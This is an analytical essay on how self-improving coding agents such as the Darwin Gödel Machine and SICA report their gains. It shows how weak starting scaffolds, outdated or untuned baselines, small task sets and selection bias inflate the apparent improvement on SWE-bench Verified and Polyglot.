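# Weak starting agents and outdated baselines in claims that AI agents improved themselves

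## What a self-improvement score is measured against

A self-improving coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and also edits its own instructions and tools. It tries each new version on a set of programming tasks and usually keeps the edit if the score is good. Researchers report the percentage of tasks the agent solved before and after this process. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its agent went from solving 20.0% to 50.0% of a subset of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test.

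The size of the improvement depends on the baseline, the score that the 50.0% is compared with. The 50.0% is 30 points higher than the score of the starting agent, the version from which the search began. It is 11 points higher than the 39.0% reached in one of the paper's ablations, which are reruns of the system with one component removed. In that rerun, the starting agent made every edit, so improvements to the agent never fed back into the editing. OpenHands, a hand-designed open-source agent, scored 51.0% with the same language model on the same 200 tasks, one point higher than the self-improved agent. The best closed-source agents of the time scored higher still, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

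None of these readings is wrong. The 30 points show that the search found something useful. But the phrase "self-improving AI" tends to suggest that the search found something people had not already built, and the 30 points don't show whether it did.

### Model, scaffold and agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test by itself. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the code, prompts and tools around the model that let it do so. It assembles the model's input, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and determines when to stop. The model and scaffold together make an agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes this as A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters, or weights, and Σ is the scaffold, which the paper divides into prompts, memory, tools and control logic.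 Retraining a model changes θ, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine changes only Σ and leaves the model as its developer released it.

A test score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noted when describing its own tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that results can vary significantly with the scaffold even when the model stays the same. How much they vary is less settled. In an extreme case, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of an easier set of tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. For newer models, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* puts the difference at up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a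 standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found much smaller differences. With the model held fixed, scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. Token use varied far more, with some scaffolds using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. These results are compatible with the 2.7% because that figure came from an early, crude scaffold, whereas Vats and Golev compared established ones. A poor scaffold can probably waste most of a model's ability, while good scaffolds perform fairly similarly. If so, a search can gain points easily only if it starts from a crude scaffold.

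A scaffold can also suit one model and not another. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), an agent from EPAM solved 53% of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 26% with GPT-4o, which solved 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. The paper attributes 68% of the variation in ability to the model, 24% to the scaffold and 7% to the particular pairing, but these estimates are very uncertain. In a fit with ten models and ten scaffolds, the interval for the scaffold's share ran from 2% to 39%. Comparing scaffolds therefore requires keeping the model fixed, just as the maintainers of SWE-bench compare models by running them all in one minimal scaffold.

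An agent's headroom is the difference between its score and the best score reachable with the same model. Nobody knows the best reachable score exactly, but the score of any good agent built on the model gives a lower limit. OpenHands had scored 51.0% on those 200 tasks, so an agent at 20.0% had at least 31 points of headroom, of which the search gained 30.

Other searches start much higher. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. That gain of 25.6 points removed 64% of the starting agent's failures, while the larger gain from 20% to 50% removed only 37.5%. The tests differ, so these figures can't rank the methods, but they show that a gain is hard to interpret without its starting score.

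### The self-improvement loop

Most of these systems run some version of the following loop.

1. The search program picks one agent from the versions it has stored. At the beginning there is only the starting agent.
2. A language model reads the logs of tasks on which that agent failed and proposes a change, such as a better tool for editing files.
3. The agent writes the change into a copy of its own code.
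4. The new version attempts a set of test tasks and receives a score.
5. The search program stores the new version or drops it, and the loop begins again.

The systems differ most in the last step. A greedy search always builds on the version with the highest score so far. Zhang and colleagues store every version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later edit may turn a poor version into a good one. Their search favours high scorers with few descendants, but it can select any stored agent with an imperfect score. They ran 80 rounds. Because testing uses the most resources, they tested each new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it passed, and tested only the strongest on a total of 200. Ren, Rong and colleagues removed task scores from the loop, which is why they use the term "evaluation-free" in their title.

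When scores guide the loop, the paper uses them both to select agents and to report the result. An agent can score highest partly because it suits those particular tasks or was lucky on them. Held-out tasks, which are not used in the search, give a less biased measurement of the final agent.

### How SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot grade an agent

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a real issue that a user or developer reported and that the project later fixed. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it must change the code to resolve the issue. The grading program then runs two groups of tests, neither of which the agent sees. Tests in the first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has solved the issue. Tests in the second group passed both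 before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

The word "Verified" refers to human checking. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three developers per task, and discarded 68.3% of them for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other problems. The 500 tasks come from what remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 of the 500 that a strong model could not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or one in six of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the test.

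These defects distort some comparisons more than others. Two scaffolds around the same model have access to the same memorized fixes, so memorization distorts the difference between their scores less than it distorts either score. Flawed tasks matter little at a score of 50% but a good deal above 80%, where few sound tasks remain unsolved. Test scores also don't show whether the code is good enough to use. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Their acceptance rate, adjusted for how often they accepted the original human fixes, was about 24 percentage points below the test scores.

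Polyglot is smaller than SWE-bench, and its tasks are more self-contained. Most involve writing a program in a single file, whereas a SWE-bench task may require edits to several files in a large project. The developer of Aider, an open-source coding agent, built Polyglot from practice exercises on the website Exercism. Seven models attempted all 697 exercises available in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and the developer kept the 225 that three or fewer models solved (Aider, 2024).

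Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains that the public leaderboard gives an agent two attempts, and an agent that fails the first sees the test results before trying again. The Aider leaderboard lists the model DeepSeek R1 at 26.7% after one attempt and 56.9% after two, a difference as large as the step from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt and never showed the agent the results, so their Polyglot scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's, although both are percentages on a test of the same name.

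### Gain and standard error

Two quantities are enough to read most of the reported results. One is the gain:

gain = final score − baseline score

The other is the standard error, which estimates how far a score is likely to stray by chance because the test contains a limited number of tasks. For an agent that solves a share p of n tasks:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula treats the tasks as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. At a score of 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so the standard error with 50 tasks is √(0.25/50) = 0.071, or about 7 points. Quadrupling the number of tasks to 200 halves the error to 3.5 points, and with all 500 it is 2.2. A range of two standard errors on either side covers the true value about 95% of the time, so a score of 50% on 50 tasks is compatible with a true score of about 36% to 64%.

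A gain is the difference between two scores, so it contains the error of both. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gain is the square root of the sum of their squares. With 200 tasks on each side, the difference between 50% and 20% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the 30-point gain is far larger than that. The 11-point gain over the ablation is a little more than twice its standard error on the same assumption, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The one-point difference between OpenHands and the self-improved agent is two tasks out of 200, which is too small to separate the two agents.

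The formula doesn't account for variation between runs of the whole search. A second run might produce a better or worse agent, and adding test tasks to the first run can't reveal that. The formula also ignores the bias from picking the highest scorer. If ten agents all have a true score of 50% and each takes a test of 200 tasks with independent errors, the highest of the ten scores will be about 5 points too high on average. Agents tested on the same tasks share part of their error, so the real bias is usually smaller, but it still inflates the winner's score.

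### Three faults in a baseline

Running more tasks reduces chance errors, but it does not correct the error from a badly chosen baseline. Researchers can choose a baseline badly in three ways.

A weak starting agent makes the gain larger, because the gain is the final score minus the starting score. For example, a search may start at 20% with a model that Anthropic had already brought to 49% with a simple prompt and two tools. The final score can be accurate even though the gain is misleading. Comparing the final score with a good outside agent's score corrects the impression.

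An outdated comparison agent was once a fair baseline, but better agents have since appeared. For example, a paper might claim to match the best agents based on last year's leaderboard. Such scores become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro within eight months. A score can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that model performance improved significantly in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environment and token limits.

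A comparison agent may be up to date but not tuned to the test. For example, a search may spend 80 rounds adapting one agent to a set of tasks and then compare it with a rival that ran once on its default settings. OpenAI ran open-source scaffolds untuned in 2024, and said so in a footnote. That was reasonable for introducing a test, but such scores are easy for an optimized agent to beat. Equal tuning means that the baseline gets the same number of trials, the same data and the same information as the new method. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that try to improve machine-learning code, meets this standard only in part. It runs the original code on the same hardware as the agent's version, with the same time budget and the same grader, so extra computing power in the final run cannot explain a win. But nobody searches for better settings for the original code, which runs as its programmers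 left it.

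## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a deliberately limited starting agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so their system tests each change instead. "Darwin" refers to its population of agents, in which new versions descend from older ones. Zhang and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI, presented the system in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

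### How the search picks and tests agents

In each round, the search picks a parent from its archive of all working agents so far. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the task's hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that improvement in a copy of its own code. The agents use Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic released in October 2024, both to edit their code and to solve SWE-bench tasks.

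Two numbers determine an agent's chance of becoming a parent: its score α, as a fraction of tasks solved, and the number n of its children that can still edit code. Together they give a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The search picks parents at random, with probability proportional to these weights. The first factor is about 0.05 for an agent scoring 20% and 0.5 for one scoring 50%, so if both have the same number of children, the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. The second factor is larger for agents with fewer children. An agent scoring 50% with nine children has about the same chance of being picked as a childless agent scoring 20%.

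The first 10 test tasks check whether a new agent can still edit code, and only 51.3% of the 80 new agents could. An agent went on from 60 tasks to the full 200 only if it solved over 40% of the 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive. The whole run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while two ablations cost about $10,000 per run.

### The reported gains

On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. For Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search in which OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks and Claude still edited the agents. The score on that search's 50 tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Because 50 tasks is a small sample, they then ran the full set, on which the starting agent scored 14.2% and the final agent 30.7%.

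The full-set scores are the better evidence. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, but the final agent scored 7 points lower on the full one, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. Chance may explain part of the drop, since a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points. Selection bias would also shrink the gain, because the search had picked this agent for its score on those 50 tasks. If the agent solved the same 19 of the 50 again, it solved about 29% of the other 175, still twice the starting agent's rate. So the Polyglot search did find changes that also help on tasks it had not used.

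SWE-bench Verified has no such check. The search used all 200 tasks behind the 50.0% score, and Zhang and colleagues report no score on the other 300. They also report only one search on SWE-bench. On Polyglot they ran the search three times and averaged 40.7% on the small set, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the reported 38.0% was not a lucky run.

### The starting agent beside Anthropic's agent

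Zhang and colleagues say they kept their starting agent "intentionally lightweight" to demonstrate self-improvement clearly. It had a short prompt and two tools: a bash tool for running shell commands and an edit tool for viewing and changing files.

An agent with the same basic design already existed for the same model. Anthropic's *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025) describes a prompt, a bash tool and an edit tool with which the model solved 49% of all 500 tasks. Anthropic also wanted a minimal scaffold that left the workflow to the model. The two agents differ in the details of the edit tool and the prompt.

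| | Starting agent | Anthropic's agent | Final agent of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands | Bash tool | Bash tool with the same description | Bash tool, unchanged |
| Viewing a file | Whole file | Whole file or a range of lines | Whole file or a range of lines |
| Changing a file | Overwrite the whole file | Replace a piece of text, insert text, undo | Replace a piece of text |
| Work steps suggested in the prompt | None | Five | None |
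| Attempts at a task | One | One | Up to three, then a choice among them |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 20.0% | 49% | 50.0% |
| Tasks | 200 | 500 | 200 |

The two bash descriptions match word for word, including the example of how to view lines 10 to 25 of a file. The edit descriptions share several sentences, including the rule that a directory listing goes two levels deep. But the starting agent's edit description ends with "No partial/line-range edits or partial viewing are supported." Its edit tool looks like a copy of Anthropic's with the most useful commands removed.

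Anthropic had put considerable work into those commands. It tried several ways for the model to specify an edit and found string replacement the most reliable. The model supplies a piece of the existing text and its replacement. The tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error so the model can try again.

An editing tool with line ranges and string replacement was already public when Zhang and colleagues were writing in April 2025. The change log in Anthropic's *Text editor tool* dates the first version to 22 October 2024. *The Dawn of GUI Agent* (2024), a case study of Claude's ability to operate a computer, reproduced the tool's instructions the following month.

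Without string replacement, the starting agent's edit tool can change one line of a 2,000-line file only by rewriting the whole file, and any mistake in the rewrite can break code that worked before. The tool also cuts off long output, so the model may overwrite a file without having seen all of it. The model could instead use shell commands to view and edit parts of a file, but the edit tool steered it towards the clumsier method of rewriting the whole file.

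Other scores suggest how much this scaffold lowered the model's score. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20.0% in the starting agent, while Claude 3 Opus, an older and weaker model, scored 22% in Anthropic's scaffold. The SWE-bench leaderboard of Princeton's HAL team lists one run of the upgraded Sonnet at 38.0%, which is below 49% but almost twice the starting agent's score.

### What the search added

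Zhang and colleagues print the code changes that lead from the starting agent to the final one. There are six, in this order:

1. The agent checks that its solution changes something besides test files, and otherwise tries again, up to three times.
2. The edit tool can show a range of lines.
3. String replacement takes the place of overwriting the whole file.
4. When the conversation gets too long for the model, the agent summarizes the older part.
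5. The agent produces up to three solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each and picks the best.
6. Each new attempt sees the earlier solutions and their test results.

The second and third changes recreate features that people had already built into Anthropic's tool. As in that tool, the new viewing option is called `view_range` and uses −1 for the end of the file. String replacement also works the same way, taking an `old_str` and a `new_str` and failing if the old text occurs more than once. The code doesn't show whether the models reproduced the published tool from their training data or arrived at the same design independently.

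The agent that first had string replacement scored 40.5%. By that point the search had gained 20.5 of its 30 points through a retry rule and two features of a published tool. The last three changes added the remaining 9.5 points. Anthropic's agent had nothing like them, so they are more likely to be a real addition to existing designs. They also make the agent more expensive to run, since it may attempt each task three times. A fair comparison would give Anthropic's agent three attempts and the same method of choosing among them.

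Missing commands, however, probably do not explain the whole gap between 20% and 49%. Another agent in the archive gained commands for editing single lines and words but kept the option to overwrite whole files, and it scored only 23.3%. The best agent from the Polyglot search gained the rest of Anthropic's commands (line ranges, string replacement, insertion and undo) in a single change. It also kept the overwrite command, and it scored 24.5% on SWE-bench. Perhaps better commands help little as long as the model can still overwrite whole files, but this is only a guess, because these agents differ in other ways as well. The five work steps in Anthropic's prompt, which include reproducing the error before fixing it and rerunning the script afterwards, may also account for some of the gap.

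### One score, three gains

The final score of 50.0% gives a different gain for each baseline:

- against the starting agent: 50.0 − 20.0 = +30.0 points
- against Anthropic's agent: 50.0 − 49 = about +1 point
- against OpenHands: 50.0 − 51.0 = −1.0 point

The comparison with Anthropic's agent is approximate because the task sets differ. SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 projects, but the 200 tasks come from three: 153 from the web framework Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. A set that is about three-quarters Django may be easier or harder than the full test. The 60 tasks that every surviving agent attempted come from Django and Sphinx alone. This narrow selection probably did not turn the agents into Django specialists, since the instructions to o1 ruled out project-specific improvements and the six changes are all general.

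OpenHands scored 53.0% on all 500 tasks and 51.0% on the 200, which allows a rough correction. If the smaller set was also 2 points harder for Anthropic's agent, that agent would have scored about 47% on it, and the final agent of the search would be 3 points ahead. It would be better to count how many of the 200 tasks Anthropic's agent solved, and its results for individual tasks are available. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* uses them to compare the two hand-designed agents, but it gives totals only for the full 500.

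Zhang and colleagues chose OpenHands because it was the highest entry on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, as of 16 April 2025, that was both open source and "checked", meaning that the SWE-bench team had access to the system and could reproduce its results. This rule is sensible because it excludes agents that nobody outside a company can examine. The OpenHands entry was from October 2024, so it was almost six months old by then. It used the same Claude model as the search, so the comparison isolates the effect of the scaffold.

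But OpenHands is not an independent example of human design. According to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, it reused Anthropic's prompt and edit tool, including the tool's description, parameters and code. It added a short system message and its own description of the bash tool. Its prompt mistakenly named two different locations for the project, and in the logs, the model searches for a folder that did not exist. So the −1 and the +1 both compare the final agent with essentially one hand-made design, which Anthropic had published before the search.

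These two near-copies also show roughly how noisy such comparisons are. OpenHands solved 265 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic's agent solved 245, but only 205 were the same, so on 100 tasks one agent succeeded and the other failed. Xingyao Wang, an OpenHands developer, commented that even the same code usually gives different results each time it runs on the same tasks. If two agents disagree on a fifth of 200 tasks, or 40 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √40/200, or 3 points. Gains of +1, +3 and −1 are all within that error. On this evidence, the search matched a good, simple hand-designed agent, with no sign that it surpassed one.

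That is still an achievement for an automated search that began at 20%, but a smaller one than Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* suggests to the public by predicting that such systems could soon outperform hand-designed ones. The prediction may prove right, but a rise from 20% to 50% is weak support for it when the hand-designed agents already scored about 50%.

### Aider on Polyglot

The paper's claim that its final agent beat a hand-designed one is based on a comparison with Aider on the Polyglot test. Aider is a natural choice because its developer built the test and had worked on the agent for about a year. Zhang and colleagues measured Aider's score themselves, on the same 50 tasks as their own agents. They show the score as a line in a chart but do not state the number. Aider scored higher than the starting agent, and they write that the final agent "far surpasses" Aider.

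Sakana AI repeats that phrase but applies it to the 30.7% score on the full set. The paper compares the agents on the 50 tasks, where the final agent scored 38.0%. The search had selected that agent for doing well on those tasks. Its score was 7 points lower on the full set, so its lead over Aider might be smaller there too.

Zhang and colleagues also allowed each agent only one attempt, which they consider closer to real use. Aider's developer had tested it under the leaderboard's rule of two attempts with feedback in between. The comparison is fair in the sense that both agents faced the same restriction, but the search adapted its agent to the one-attempt rule over 80 rounds, while nobody adapted Aider. The final agent writes up to three solutions before it submits anything, running its own tests on each and using the output to improve the next.

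The paper's description of the Aider setup also doesn't name the language model inside Aider. If it wasn't o3-mini, which the final agent used, the difference could come from the model as well as the scaffold. The result supports only the claim that the search produced an agent better than an unadapted Aider on 50 single-attempt tasks. Showing that the agent beat what people could design for those conditions would require comparing it with a version of Aider tuned for them.

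### Transfer to other models

A scaffold that is better in general should also help models that were not used in the search. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the starting and final agents with other models.

| Test | Model | Starting agent | Final agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
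| SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| Polyglot, full set | o3-mini, used in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot, full set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot, full set | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

On SWE-bench, the improvements clearly carry over to other models. The largest gain, 40.5 points, is with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search never used, and this rules out the idea that the final agent only exploits quirks of one model. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting agent, while it did almost 10 points better in the final one. The starting scaffold seems to have kept both models near 20% regardless of their ability. If so, part of the 40.5-point gain comes from removing a limitation that Anthropic's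 users never had.

On Polyglot, the gains with other models are very small. A difference of 1.3 points on 225 tasks is three tasks, far too few to distinguish from chance. Zhang and colleagues read these results as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but only the SWE-bench scores support this. Switching the starting agent's model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), with no other changes, raised its Polyglot score to 32.0%, slightly above the 30.7% that the final agent reached with o3-mini after 80 rounds of search.

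The nature of the tasks plausibly explains this. Most Polyglot tasks require the agent to write one file from scratch, so a tool that overwrites whole files is hardly a handicap. Claude had little trouble with these tasks using the starting agent, so the search had little to fix. It is less clear why o3-mini did so badly with the same scaffold. The search apparently fixed some difficulty that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not.

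The best evidence for a general improvement comes from testing each search's final agent on the other benchmark. The final agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent selected on Polyglot itself. No Polyglot task had influenced the design of the SWE-bench agent, so this was a held-out test, and the agent still achieved nearly the full gain. The agent selected on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points over the starting agent on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%, which is about one standard error.

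### The case for starting low

Zhang and colleagues had good reason to begin with a simple agent, because they wanted to know whether an agent could improve itself at all, and improvement is easier to detect from a low start. If the search had begun with an agent that scored 49%, the final agent would have needed roughly 59% to show a clear gain. This is because, with 200 tasks, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points if the errors are independent. A search that found real but modest improvements might have looked like a failure.

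Starting with a weak agent also tests the method on a problem with a known answer. People had already found that string replacement works better than overwriting files, and the search found this too, using failure logs and scores. This is evidence that the method can identify a useful change when one exists. It is only weak evidence about whether the method can keep improving the agent once the known improvements are in place, which AI systems would need to do to take over their own development.

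The ablations are the main evidence about the search method. On SWE-bench the full system reached 50.0%. It reached 23.0% without the archive, when the search always modified the latest working agent, 39.7% with a greedy choice of parents, and 39.0% when the starting agent made all the edits. On the 50 Polyglot tasks the same three ablations scored 14.0%, 30.0% and 28.0%, against 38.0% for the full system. All of these searches began with the same weak agent, so its weakness can't explain why some ended higher than others. The results fall in the same order on both tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although Zhang and colleagues report only one result per ablation on each test.

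This defence largely works for the archive and the selection rule. The greedy search started from the same agent and could use its own improved agents as editors, yet it finished 10 points lower than the full system. Its 39.7% is close to the 40.5% of the agent that had just gained string replacement. Perhaps the greedy search made the easy repairs and then got stuck, while the archive let the full system go further. If so, the archive might be just as useful with a stronger starting agent, where only the harder improvements remain.

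The ablation in which the starting agent makes every edit is more doubtful. It is meant to show the value of self-improvement, since agents that get better at coding should also get better at rewriting themselves. But in the ablation, an agent that can only overwrite whole files has to do all the rewriting for 80 rounds, while in the full system better editors take over as soon as the search finds them. Only 32.5% of the new agents in the ablation could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system, as one would expect from a poor editor. Some of the 11-point difference may therefore reflect how bad the starting agent was at editing. With Anthropic's agent as the fixed editor, the ablation could come much closer to the full system.

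To decide this, researchers would need to give the starting agent Anthropic's edit tool and prompt, then repeat the full search and the ablations. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, the starting agent and its logs, so others could make the substitution. *SWE-Edit* (2026), which tests a new way of dividing viewing and editing between models, already uses Anthropic's stronger two-tool agent as its baseline and describes it as current best practice.

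## SICA: a large gain without an outside agent for comparison

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, started with a slightly lower score than the Darwin Gödel Machine and gained more. Its score rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified over 15 rounds of self-editing, according to *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), presented in a talk at an ICLR 2025 workshop. Most of the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the model that the Darwin Gödel Machine used on SWE-bench Verified, and one component ran on OpenAI's o3-mini.

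### A search that rewards speed and low cost

SICA's search is greedy. After each round of tests, the best agent so far looks through the archive of earlier agents and their results, chooses an improvement and writes it into its own code. ADAS, an earlier system, used one fixed agent to improve another. Robeyns and colleagues instead had the agent improve itself, hoping that the improvements would compound. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they did not rerun the search with a fixed agent making the edits, so their results don't show whether the improvements compounded.

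The best agent is the one with the highest utility, which combines score, cost and time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

The formula treats any cost above $10 as $10. After 300 seconds, the program cancels the agent and halves its utility for that task. An agent that solves a task in 130 seconds for $2 gets 0.84, and one that fails with the same time and cost gets 0.34. An agent that gave up immediately, at no cost, would get 0.50, while one that spends $2 and has a correct solution in place when the time runs out gets 0.35.

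The search also averaged in scores from 50 problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, and from two tests that Robeyns and colleagues built, one on editing files and one on finding where a project defines a given name. Using these other scores should reduce the selection bias in the 53%, because the agents weren't chosen on the 50 SWE-bench tasks alone. Some bias remains, because those tasks still helped to choose the agents and there was no held-out set.

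### An elaborate agent with a crude editing tool

Robeyns and colleagues write that they started with "a sophisticated coding agent", but in a figure caption in the same paper they describe the starting point as "the minimal code required to support initial self-improvement." They also call the agent minimal in their README, which is copied on the software's Ecosyste.ms catalogue page, *self_improving_coding_agent*. There they write that the agent can "just about perform" the task of improving itself and lacks efficient file-editing tools.

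The two descriptions fit different parts of the agent, whose organization was elaborate but whose tools were basic. A main agent received each task but had no tools for doing the work, so it delegated to three sub-agents, one for coding, one for general problem-solving and one, running o3-mini, for reasoning. Another model, the overseer, checked on them every 30 seconds and could warn or cancel an agent that was stuck in a loop. The agent's tools let it open and close files, run shell commands and use a calculator, but the only editing tool overwrote the whole file.

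Much of this structure was meant for self-editing, where a single round could take about an hour. Sub-agents keep the main agent's input from filling up with detail, and an overseer is useful when no person is monitoring the run. On a test task with a five-minute limit, the same structure uses up time. In one run that the paper presents as representative, the system spent 134 seconds on a maths problem, calling the reasoning sub-agent three times and having another sub-agent write a program to check the answer.

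The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent edited in the same slow way. An agent can therefore have many components and still be poorly equipped for SWE-bench. Anthropic's much simpler agent had already reached 49% on that benchmark with the same main model.

The time limit probably made the first agent look even weaker. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that it may have lowered the first scores below what one would expect from the model, especially on SWE-bench. They also say that much of the early improvement came from faster editing and lower cost, which SWE-bench scores don't normally reflect to the same degree. Under a five-minute limit, an agent that cuts a repair from six minutes to four may turn a failure into a success, but without the limit its score would stay the same. The faster agent is better for anyone paying for it, but it can't necessarily solve harder problems. The paper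 doesn't report how many of the first agent's failures were timeouts, so readers can't tell how much of the 36-point gain came from speed.

### Sixteen agents on the same 50 tasks

The paper lists the edits behind the first 14 new agents and the scores of all 15.

| Agent | Edit that produced it | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (starting agent) | 17% | 65% |
| 1 | Tool that chooses how to edit a file | 14% | 62% |
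| 2 | Cheaper overwriting of whole files | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | Better edits that change only part of a file | 22% | 64% |
| 4 | Simpler tests for the editing code | 38% | 54% |
| 5 | Tool that summarizes code | 30% | 59% |
| 6 | Clean-up of the editing tool's input | 37% | 64% |
| 7 | Tracking of file changes | 33% | 58% |
| 8 | Shorter output after edits | 27% | 64% |
| 9 | Tool that finds where code defines a name | 47% | 61% |
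| 10 | Direct routing of editing tasks | 46% | 66% |
| 11 | Special handling of files over 100 KB | 44% | 70% |
| 12 | Text search added to the name finder | 44% | 64% |
| 13 | Shorter edit output, adapted to the code | 27% | 61% |
| 14 | Name finder that reads only relevant code | 53% | 67% |
| 15 | Not described | 51% | 71% |

The gain from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points if the errors are independent. The true gain is therefore probably between 18 and 54 points, and chance alone can't explain it.

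However, the 53% is the highest of the 16 scores, and the scores vary widely. Agent 9 scored 47%, agent 13 scored 27% and agent 14 scored 53%. All the agents faced the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty can't explain this. Either the edits changed the agents or the same agent would score differently on another run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured the second effect on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, with standard deviations above 1.5 points even at the least random model setting. If those figures refer to all 500 tasks, the standard deviation on 50 tasks would be about three times as large, or roughly 5 points, and the standard deviation of the difference between two runs would be about 7 points.

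By that measure, the fall from 44% to 27% is too big to confidently attribute to luck, and edit 13 may have done real harm. Later agents don't seem to have been built on it. Agent 14 was probably built on agent 12, because a rough calculation from the average scores, costs and times gives agent 12 a higher utility than agent 13, and agent 14's edit refines the name finder that agent 12 had changed. The differences among 44%, 46%, 47%, 51% and 53% could be luck, so the table gives no good reason to believe that agent 14 was better than agent 9.

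Averages over several agents are steadier than single scores. Agents 0 to 3 average about 18%, agents 4 to 8 average 33% and agents 9 to 15 average 45%, which suggests a still large gain of about 27 points. The second rise came with the name finder, which plausibly helps an agent navigate a big project, and scores on the name-finding test rose too. The first rise is harder to explain. Three edits to the editing tools had brought the score only from 17% to 22%, and the jump to 38% came with an edit that simplified some tests. The editing tools may have needed several rounds of changes to work properly, or agent 4's score may have been luck. Either way, the table doesn't support crediting particular edits with particular gains.

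On LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 65% to 71%. That is a gain of three problems out of 50, less than one standard error of the difference. The abstract lists it among the performance gains, but the main text describes it as a subtle improvement.

No whole number of solved tasks out of 50 gives the starting score of 17%, since 8 gives 16% and 9 gives 18%. Nine of the 16 SWE-bench scores are odd percentages and have the same problem. Perhaps the program left out some tasks that failed to run, since 8 out of 47 is 17%. But no single number of tasks from 30 to 50 produces all 16 scores, so the number left out would have had to vary between agents. Half credit for timed-out tasks or an average over two runs could also produce odd percentages. Robeyns and colleagues give no explanation. Half a task is small beside a gain of 36 points, but if the set of counted tasks did change, some of the movement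 in the table comes from that.

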